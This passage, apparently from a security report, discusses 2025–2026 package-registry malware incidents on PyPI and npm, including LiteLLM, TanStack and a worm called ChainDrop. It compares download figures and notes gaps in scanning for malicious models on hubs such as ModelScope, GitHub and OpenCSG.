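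Fast removal also depends on a small staff. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI's only full-time safety engineer handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, with help from volunteers and outside reporters. On npm, the researcher raised the alarm about TanStack quickly, but the registry's rules stopped the maintainers from withdrawing versions that other packages depended on, and the files stayed available for hours.

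The October attack on LiteLLM appears to have reached a smaller share of the package's normal downloads than the March attack. In March, malicious versions were downloaded about a third as many times as LiteLLM normally would have been during the exposure window. In October, the share was roughly a fifth. Wiz estimated 49,000 malicious downloads in an hour and 44 minutes, when LiteLLM would normally have had about 237,000, based on 23 million a week. After the first attack, more users may have pinned their versions or started waiting before installing new releases. But the March figure is PyPI's count and the October figure is a security firm's estimate, so the difference could also come from the method.

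Worms, however, are making defence harder, because one break-in can now lead to malicious versions of hundreds of packages, as happened with ChainDrop in August. Registries now remove each malicious version faster, but attackers publish many more at a time. There is no good evidence that the harm from a typical attack has fallen.

Protection is also very uneven. A frontier developer can keep approved copies of its libraries, delay updates and pay people to watch for intrusions. A small company that installs the newest version of everything has none of these protections unless its tools provide them by default. People who download models are worse off, because scanners may miss malicious models or flag safe ones, and many of the attacks of 2026 didn't involve the files that scanners handle best. Outside Hugging Face, models may not be scanned at all. When Pradhan and colleagues uploaded their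 test models to ModelScope and GitHub, they found no model scanner on either site, and the scanner on OpenCSG, another hub, never examined the files.
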